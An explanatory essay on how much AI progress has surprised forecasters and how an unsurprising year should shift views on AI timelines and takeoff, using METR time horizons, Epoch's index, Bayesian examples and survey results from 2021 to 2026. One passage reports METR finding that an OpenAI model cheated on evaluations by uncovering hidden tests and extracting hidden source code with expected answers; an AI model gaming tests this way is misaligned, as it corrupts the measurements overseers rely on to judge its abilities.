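# How much AI progress surprises forecasters, and whether a year without major surprises should change views on AI timelines and takeoff

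## Timelines, takeoff and the question an unsurprising year raises

Academics, professional forecasters and employees of AI companies all make AI forecasts, which attach dates and probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence. They disagree mostly about when AI will reach certain milestones, such as doing AI research without human help (timelines), and about how fast things will change around that point (takeoff). These forecasts look years or decades ahead, but the evidence arrives gradually, through individual model releases and benchmark scores.

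Much of that evidence is unsurprising. A year passes, AI improves about as much as a forecaster expected (which may be a great deal), and the main results fall within the ranges the forecaster wrote down beforehand. Should this change the forecaster's view of the next decade?

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter but that they felt somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They credited the added confidence to better modelling and a better evidence base. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) had changed their forecasts sharply, chiefly because the non-profit evaluator METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast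 as before. So 2026 as a whole did surprise at least these forecasters. But quiet stretches do happen, and to work out how one should change a forecast, it helps to be exact about what a forecast is.

### Timelines

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The median leaves out most of the forecast. Suppose that at the start of 2027, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give the end of 2032 as their median for the same milestone.

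| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 10% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| Ben | 12% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 88% |

Anna is fairly sure of her date. Ben thinks the milestone may be nearly here, but also that some obstacle may delay it for decades. He gives the coming year twelve times the probability that Anna does, and dates after 2040 ten times (30% against 3%). Their medians alone would suggest that they agree, but they would probably want quite different precautions. They would also read an uneventful 2027 differently, because Anna was already nearly certain that the milestone would not arrive that year, while Ben had given it about one chance in eight.

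Forecasts are often conditional too. The November dates from Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. If governments or companies did slow it down and the milestone came late, the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Milestones

A forecast date means little unless the milestone it refers to is defined. The nearest milestone in common use is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this point and still employ engineers who contribute a good deal, as long as losing them would hurt it less than losing the AI.

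Full automation of AI research comes when AI systems can carry on AI research and development without human labour. This requires more than writing code, since someone or something must also choose the experiments and judge the results. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026) that coding is only one part of AI research, and takes up a shrinking share of staff time as AI takes it over. The AI Futures forecasters use a closely related milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

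General AI, or AGI, is the loosest of these terms. Some writers use it to mean AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The AI Futures forecasters use a higher standard, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all such tasks. Forecasters who use the lower standard will tend to give earlier dates even if they are no more optimistic about the technology.

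For this reason, one cannot directly compare dates for different milestones. A person who says 2028 for the automated coder may not disagree with one who says 2035 for general AI, since a single person could consistently hold both views. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, however, did disagree about the same milestone. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project published their medians for the automated coder, which were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, although later events have overtaken both dates. The reactions to the November update contain another real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, while the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that under 50%, but not by much.

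### Takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one level of ability or influence to a much higher one. Some writers measure the time from roughly human-level ability in research to ability far beyond it, and others the time from a modest effect on the economy to an explosive one. In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff by the share of human jobs AI can do, weighted by economic value. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his model predicted that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them. Companies would still have to adapt the systems to particular work and supply the machinery, so AI might take over those jobs a good deal later than it becomes able to do them.

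The same blog describes three ways AI progress might unfold. With no takeoff, AI does nothing to speed up AI research and the field moves at a constant pace. In a gradual takeoff, early systems help researchers a little and later systems help them a lot, so progress keeps accelerating. In a sudden takeoff, AI stays well below human level until some key insight brings it to that level or past it.

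People have long called the gradual version "slow takeoff", and the name has caused confusion. If AI went from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing every job in three years, that would not feel slow to anyone living through it. AI is also more capable at any given date during the gradual takeoff than it would be on the sudden path, because it helps with the research from early on. So someone who expects a slow takeoff should, other things equal, expect impressive AI sooner.

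Timelines concern how long the wait is, and takeoff speed concerns what happens around the end of it. Either can be short while the other is long. Davidson's 2023 model put human-level AI at about 2043, two decades away, and still had the run from 20% to 100% of jobs take only three years. Wiblin's outlook in July 2026 leaves room for the reverse. He found full automation of AI research plausible by 2028, but he also thought a company might replace its whole staff with AI and see research progress merely double, because computing power for experiments would become the bottleneck. (He could equally imagine a ten- or twentyfold increase.)

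Timelines and takeoff are still connected. If AI speeds up AI research before it can automate that research fully, full automation will come sooner. The pace of research today can therefore be evidence about both.

### Two yardsticks

Judging whether a year of AI progress went as expected requires a measure that forecasters had made predictions about. Most such judgments rely on two measures.

METR's time horizon expresses ability as a length of task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. AI systems then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form the curve is

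p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human working time, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the predicted chance of success is one half. It measures how hard a task is, in human time. It is not the time for which an AI can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

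According to Wiblin, the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that, or eightfold growth in a year. By May 2026 the measure had reached its limit. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evidence on 20 November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes far longer and more open-ended tasks, with some abilities still growing exponentially and judgment lagging behind coding. Fithian (2026) also found, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that multiplying the horizon by the same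 factor does not represent the same increase in difficulty each time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, which allows comparisons between models too far apart in ability for any single test to suit both. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences and slopes are meaningful. At the start of September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's table, 162.5, with a 90% interval of about 159 to 166. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

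The rate of improvement is more informative. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year.

The two measures show fairly similar rates of progress. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points seemed to correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, which is close to Wiblin's figure of four months. The conversion is rough and may not hold for newer models.

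### How evidence moves a forecast

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move. It is easiest to use with odds. Take any two hypotheses about the future, and call the odds between them before the evidence the prior odds. Then

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

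Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast future, in which full automation of AI research comes by 2030, and a slow one, in which it comes later. The forecaster then judges that results like this year's had an 80% chance in the fast future and a 40% chance in the slow one, a likelihood ratio of 2. Even odds become 2 to 1, and the probability of the fast future rises from 50% to 67%. With the same likelihood ratio, a more sceptical forecaster who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would end at 2 to 9, or about 18%.

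Before the year began, the first forecaster gave such results a 60% chance overall, the average of 80% and 40%. The results were more likely than not, yet they still moved the forecast by 17 percentage points. If the forecaster had given them a 60% chance in each future, they would have been just as expected overall, but the ratio would have been 1 and the forecast would have stayed at 50%. The forecast moved because the results were more likely in one future than in the other.

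Wiblin similarly says that the effect of 2026's evidence on a person's timeline depends on what that person had been predicting. He found the continued four-month doubling of METR's horizon impressive, but he had expected it, so he didn't change his timeline in either direction. That is right if the doubling was about equally likely in all the futures he was considering. If it was noticeably less likely in the slower ones, it should have shortened his timeline a little, even though he expected it.

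A forecaster has learned nothing new from an unsurprising year, and should keep the same forecast, only if the year's results were about equally likely in every future the forecaster takes seriously. If the milestone didn't arrive, how much later the forecaster should now expect it depends on the chance they had given to its arriving that year. Anna, who gave it 1%, has far less to correct than Ben, who gave it 12%.

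## What counts as a surprise, and when a surprise is evidence

A surprise is an outcome to which a forecaster gave a low probability in a forecast recorded beforehand. If the milestone did arrive in 2027, it would surprise both Anna, who gave that a 1% chance, and Ben, who gave it 12%, but it would surprise Anna more. Measuring how much more requires the forecasts they wrote down beforehand.

### Measuring surprise

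For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the natural measure of surprise is the result's percentile, which is the probability the forecaster gave to results at or below the actual one. Suppose a forecaster predicts in January that the best score on some test at the end of the year will be around 60, with a 10% chance of less than 45 and a 10% chance of more than 75. If the forecast is a bell curve and the actual score is 80, the result falls at about the 96th percentile. The forecaster gave a score that high roughly a 1 in 23 chance, so it is a clear upward surprise. A score of 40 would fall at the 4th percentile and be an equally large downward surprise.

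The threshold for calling an outcome a surprise is a convention. Forecasters often quote the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and outcomes should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's range one time in five. One or two such surprises would therefore be normal in a year with ten separate questions. If the questions were independent, all ten outcomes would fall within their ranges only about 11% of the time, and that result might mean the ranges were too wide.

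Yes-or-no events have no percentile. For these one can use surprisal, which depends only on the probability p that the forecaster gave to what happened:

surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal is measured in bits, and a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. If the milestone arrived in 2027, the surprisal would be 6.6 bits for Anna and 3.1 for Ben. If it didn't, the surprisal would be 0.01 bits for Anna and 0.18 for Ben. Surprisals of independent outcomes add up, so a forecaster can total them over a year. But the total depends on how finely the possibilities were divided. Someone who splits the range of scores into twenty equally likely bands will record 4.3 bits whichever band the score falls in, and has no reason to be startled. The total is therefore meaningful only when compared with the total the forecaster should have expected.

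### Surprise, mood and hindsight

People often call a result surprising when they mean that it impressed or disappointed them. According to Wiblin, for example, GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend", but the public saw it as a massive flop.

METR's numbers support him on the trend. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes), and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives 1 hour 32 minutes (92 minutes) for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR added o3 to its chart in mid-April 2025, 112 days before it added GPT-5. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) says the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, and about every 135 days in 2025. Starting from o3's horizon, the historical rate gives 133 minutes for GPT-5 and the 2025 rate gives about 163. A forecaster who had extended the line at either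 rate would have been close. The disappointment presumably came from hopes that few people had written down as numbers.

The opposite happened a few months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 astonished programmers, who found that they could hand it whole projects, and Wiblin says it surprised him too. Yet Epoch's index was rising at about the same rate as it had since September 2024. Wiblin thinks this happened because the chance of a mistake at any one step had fallen far enough for long chains of steps to succeed. Such a change can look abrupt. If a task has 100 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A forecaster could have been right about the index and still badly wrong about when people would find the models useful, so whether progress was surprising depends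 on which of the two was forecast.

Hindsight is a different problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, and an undated claim to have seen it coming can't be checked. The arguments over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) show why dates matter. Its headline figure, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. People worried about AI became openly alarmed, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) documents. But thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that he was not surprised by the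 findings, only by how many others were, including METR's own team. He says Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

In a later post, thezvi described many of the November changes of mind as people "fixing their failure to update previously". If he's right, some of those changes are weak evidence about what happened in November. A forecaster who changes their view in November because of a fact that was public in September has a good reason, but is late. Anyone who had already taken that fact into account shouldn't count it again.

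### Surprise is not the same as evidence

Even a real surprise, measured against a dated forecast, may leave a forecaster's long-run view where it was. The likelihood ratio decides that, and in bits it is a simple subtraction:

log₂ (likelihood ratio for fast over slow) = surprisal if slow − surprisal if fast

If an outcome's surprisal is equally high under both hypotheses, it doesn't change the odds between them, however high it is. The table shows three invented outcomes for a forecaster who starts with even odds on fast or slow AI progress.

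| Outcome | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Probability overall | Surprisal overall | Chance of the fast future afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure company takes the lead, with a score everyone expected of the leader | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4.3 bits | 50% |
| The best score keeps rising at its recent rate | 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 0.6 bits | 67% |
| The rate of improvement triples | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 4.2 bits | 91% |

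The obscure company's success is a big surprise, but it is no evidence about how fast AI will progress. The tripled rate is about as surprising, and it is nearly conclusive evidence about the future pace. The continued trend is what the forecaster expected, but it still changes the forecast.

GPT-5's time horizon was expected, but it still counted as evidence. Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and such progress might have brought 8-hour horizons by August. GPT-5's horizon was unremarkable to someone extending the old trend, but it would have been unlikely if those arguments had been sound.

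One reply in tdo's thread went further. It called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at the stricter standard of 80% success strong evidence against a model in *AI 2027* in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. According to the reply, that model's curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. Reaching that from GPT-5's 25 minutes would have required a nearly tenfold increase in under five months, or a doubling about every six weeks.

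The reply was reasonable about the date, but later evidence partly supported the faster model. According to the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart reached 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. The curve had been off by months rather than years. A forecaster who had cut the odds on the faster model by a factor of two or three after GPT-5 could have raised them again more easily than one who had ruled it out.

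### Whose surprise counts

A result that doesn't surprise a group of forecasters as a whole can still surprise some of its members. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecaster expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Epoch AI notes in its review of the survey that even where the group as a whole has little reason to update, individual forecasters may have one, because their beliefs differed. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest.

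Two invented forecasters, Chloe and Dev, are predicting the score on a mathematics test. Chloe is 90% confident in a theory of slow progress, which implies a score of around 25. Dev is 90% confident in a theory of fast progress, which implies around 55. Each gives the remaining 10% to a theory of moderate progress, which implies around 40. The actual score is 40.

Suppose a score between 35 and 45 had a 45% chance under the middling theory and a 15% chance under either of the others. Then Chloe had given it

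0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 45% = 18%

and so had Dev. The middling theory accounts for 4.5 of those 18 points, so each of them should now give it 25% instead of 10%. Their average forecast was 40 before and is 40 now, and a chart of the group's record would show a perfect prediction. Both have moved all the same, and towards each other.

The score was equally unlikely under the slow and fast theories, so it didn't help decide between them. It was evidence for a third possibility that neither side had considered much. The score of 40 was also at the 50th percentile of their pooled forecasts, yet the pool assigned only 18% probability to the band around it. When a group splits into two camps, a result can be exactly in the middle of the group's forecasts even though hardly anyone predicted it.

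After a year like this, someone who simply adopts a group's median forecast can keep it, but someone with their own forecast has to check the result against it. For the same reason, thezvi and METR's staff could both respond sensibly to the Anthropic findings while updating by very different amounts. Thezvi made only minor updates towards faster progress because he had already made the major ones.

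### When nobody could have been surprised

Sometimes a year looks unsurprising because the tests could not have shown a surprise. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few months later, the larger set was no longer enough to measure the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR put it at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

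At one doubling every four months, going from 8.5 hours to 55 takes nearly eleven months. Two forecasters whose predictions for that spring were most of a year of progress apart could therefore both say that the reading was consistent with their forecasts. Suppose the true horizon was 20 hours in a slow future and 50 in a fast one. METR would probably have reported "at least 16 hours" in either case, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The reading was evidence against forecasts of two or three hours, but it could hardly distinguish between forecasts above about ten hours.

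Disputed scoring can be an even bigger problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. For example, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

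| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A forecaster might conclude from the 11.3-hour figure that progress had stalled since Mythos Preview, or from the 270-hour figure that it had accelerated sharply. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. That is a sensible way to assess a single model, but a judgment that relies on the trend can't also be fresh evidence that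 the trend has continued.

METR also warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent ones without a measurement. The longer tasks that METR added in November should raise the ceiling on what it can measure, although Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

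Other tests have similar problems. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% with different supporting software. Rival developers cannot use the latter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A forecaster who had predicted 80% without specifying the software could count the result as a surprise in either direction.

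A test for a change of pace can also fail to find one because there is too little data. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, three of its four measures showed one. The exception was a benchmark called WeirdML V2, for which Epoch had only about a year of earlier scores, so it could easily have missed a real change.

Even a precise measurement of progress depends on the scale used. Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours. If the doubling time stayed constant across that whole range, underlying progress would be speeding up, but a forecaster who had predicted the constant doubling time would see nothing unusual.

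METR's investigation of Anthropic has a different limitation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge for themselves how likely the redacted evidence would have been in a slower future, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's reading of it.

### Whether benchmarks bear on the milestone at all

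Even if the measurements were perfect, a forecaster might doubt that they indicate much about when AI will automate AI research. Epoch AI identifies this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that general AI is several decades away. Someone with Erdil's timelines may still expect fast progress on benchmarks, but think that it indicates little about when AI research will be automated.

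The disagreement is about likelihood ratios. Suppose two people both give early automation a 20% chance before a year of strong benchmark gains. The first thinks such a year had an 80% chance if automation is coming early and a 40% chance if it is coming late, and so moves to 33%. The second thinks the chances were 80% and 75%, and moves to 21%. Neither was surprised, but the first moved by 13 percentage points and the second by one. More scores of the same kind won't make their estimates agree, because they differ on how strongly such scores favor early automation.

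There is a good case for discounting benchmark results. Epoch AI says that RE-Bench, METR's benchmark for tracking the automation of AI research, consists of clean problems with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code. METR acknowledges that the people it times for its time horizon measure start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. AI agents also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

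Naam has tried to measure the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he corrects for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

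How much gaps that large weaken the benchmarks as evidence depends largely on whether they stay the same size. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at one every four months is a delay of 20 months. Benchmark progress would still be good evidence about the milestone, and forecasters would only have to shift their dates. If the gap keeps growing, benchmarks could continue to improve for a long time without the milestone being reached. Naam says the gap is growing, because from June to October 2026 OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may hand over messier work as the models improve, which would hold the figure down. His data make the sceptical reading more plausible but don't establish that the gap will last.

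Evidence from messier work would change the second person's view more. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgment and has no automatic check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Grades like these rank models but don't measure how fast they are improving, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

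## How surprised forecasters have been, 2021 to 2026

Machine learning researchers rarely write down forecasts with dates, so the record of how well people have predicted AI progress is short. Most of it comes from a few contests and surveys since 2021.

### Language models outrun the forecasts, 2021 to 2023

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, predicted how well AI would do on two tests by June 2022. The first, MMLU, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for graduate-school entrance exams. The second, MATH, consists of problems from contests for the best American high-school students, and most people with a degree would get well under half of them right. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher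 in AI forecasting, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed the results in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

| Test | Best score beforehand | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

AI gained nearly twice as many points on MMLU as the superforecasters expected. On MATH it gained about seven times as many, and they had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. Specialists also expected slow progress on MATH. Its creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected even less.

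A year later he did much better. In mid-2022 he recorded forecasts for July 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. He had seen one forecast fail badly and presumably adjusted. The tests had also become easier to forecast, because scores had already reached 50% on MATH and 68% on MMLU, which left less room to be wrong.

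Forecasts of what people could use AI for did worse. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning experts in 2016 and again in mid-2022. The 2016 forecasts held up reasonably well, although AI progressed more slowly than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The 2022 respondents thought AI would need years before it could write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer factual questions better than an expert who could use a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such things within months. Progress in 2023 was therefore not unusually surprising relative to Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, but it startled many of the experts in Grace's survey.

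### Experts and superforecasters in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is the best source on how far these misses depended on who was forecasting. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields, who answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. On four questions about AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

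| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more, and they gave the actual outcome a lower probability on all four questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the whole set of outcomes about a 1 in 500 chance on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. The questions clearly weren't independent, because a single advance in reasoning would raise most of these scores together. Both chances are therefore too low, and the 65-fold gap between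 them overstates how much better the experts did.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Their underestimates of progress were specific to AI, and both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

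One possible cause is that participants misjudged how much companies would spend on training, since people who expect smaller budgets will also expect weaker models. According to Cotra and Piper, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The institute points out that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

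### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, surveyed its readers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on how AI would progress in 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) reports that 421 people took part and that every question was optional. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that scored far higher than its predecessors on some of the tests covered in the survey.

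The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, so they were not representative of any wider group. Almost three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence", which can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad. Epoch AI notes in its review of the results that the respondents were probably more bullish about the near future of AI than almost anyone else.

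| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking contest problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
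| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The last column is the most direct published measure of how much a year of AI progress surprised forecasters. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the column shows the share whose range did contain it. That share averages 81% for the five benchmarks, very close to the expected 80%. For revenue it is 58%, so the outcome fell outside 42% of the ranges, about twice the expected 20%. However, only about a third to two-fifths of those who answered a question gave a valid range, and the OSWorld figure may rest on an earlier reading of 66.3% that Epoch AI later corrected.

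Benchmark progress in 2025 barely surprised this group, though the individual results fit that pattern a little less neatly than the medians suggest.

The pooled FrontierMath forecast of 40% matched the result because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. Those who answered before the o3 announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score of 24% exceeded that median before 2025 began. Those who answered afterwards had a median about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also forecast too high. He had thought 75% was reasonable, partly because o3's jump impressed him too much, and Epoch's own measurements later put o3 nearer 19% than 24%.

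Cybench is the one benchmark where the group's forecast was clearly too low. Some respondents relied on how hard the problems looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because that would attract scrutiny. AI Digest also gave respondents an outdated starting figure of 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

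SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which AI fell short of the median forecast. Epoch AI found this slightly puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were the cause, because estimates at the time put the error rate at 5 to 10%. An audit OpenAI released in February 2026 makes that explanation more plausible. It covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%. The forecast of 88% may therefore have been too high because the test was flawed, not because forecasters overestimated AI.

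The big miss was on revenue, and roughly half of the error came from another outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 number for OpenAI, while the three companies' real total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. Some people may also have confused annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) with the total for the year. Cotra admits on Planned Obsolescence that she did, but it didn't affect her forecast of $17 billion, because she got it by multiplying the survey's starting figure. She called this answer a complete failure, although she finished third overall.

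Forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings had mixed results. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for models' ability to act autonomously. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, mostly because they doubted that models could help beginners much. Epoch AI counts that rise as having happened too, but AI Digest had planned in mid-2025 to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, so whether this counts as a surprise is a judgment call.

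### Who should have changed their minds after 2025

Epoch AI thinks forecasters as a group shouldn't update much from overshooting on SWE-bench Verified. The survey also doesn't show individuals whether to believe forecasters with shorter timelines or those with longer ones. On the benchmarks related to AI research, respondents who expected High-Level Machine Intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean score of +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.39).

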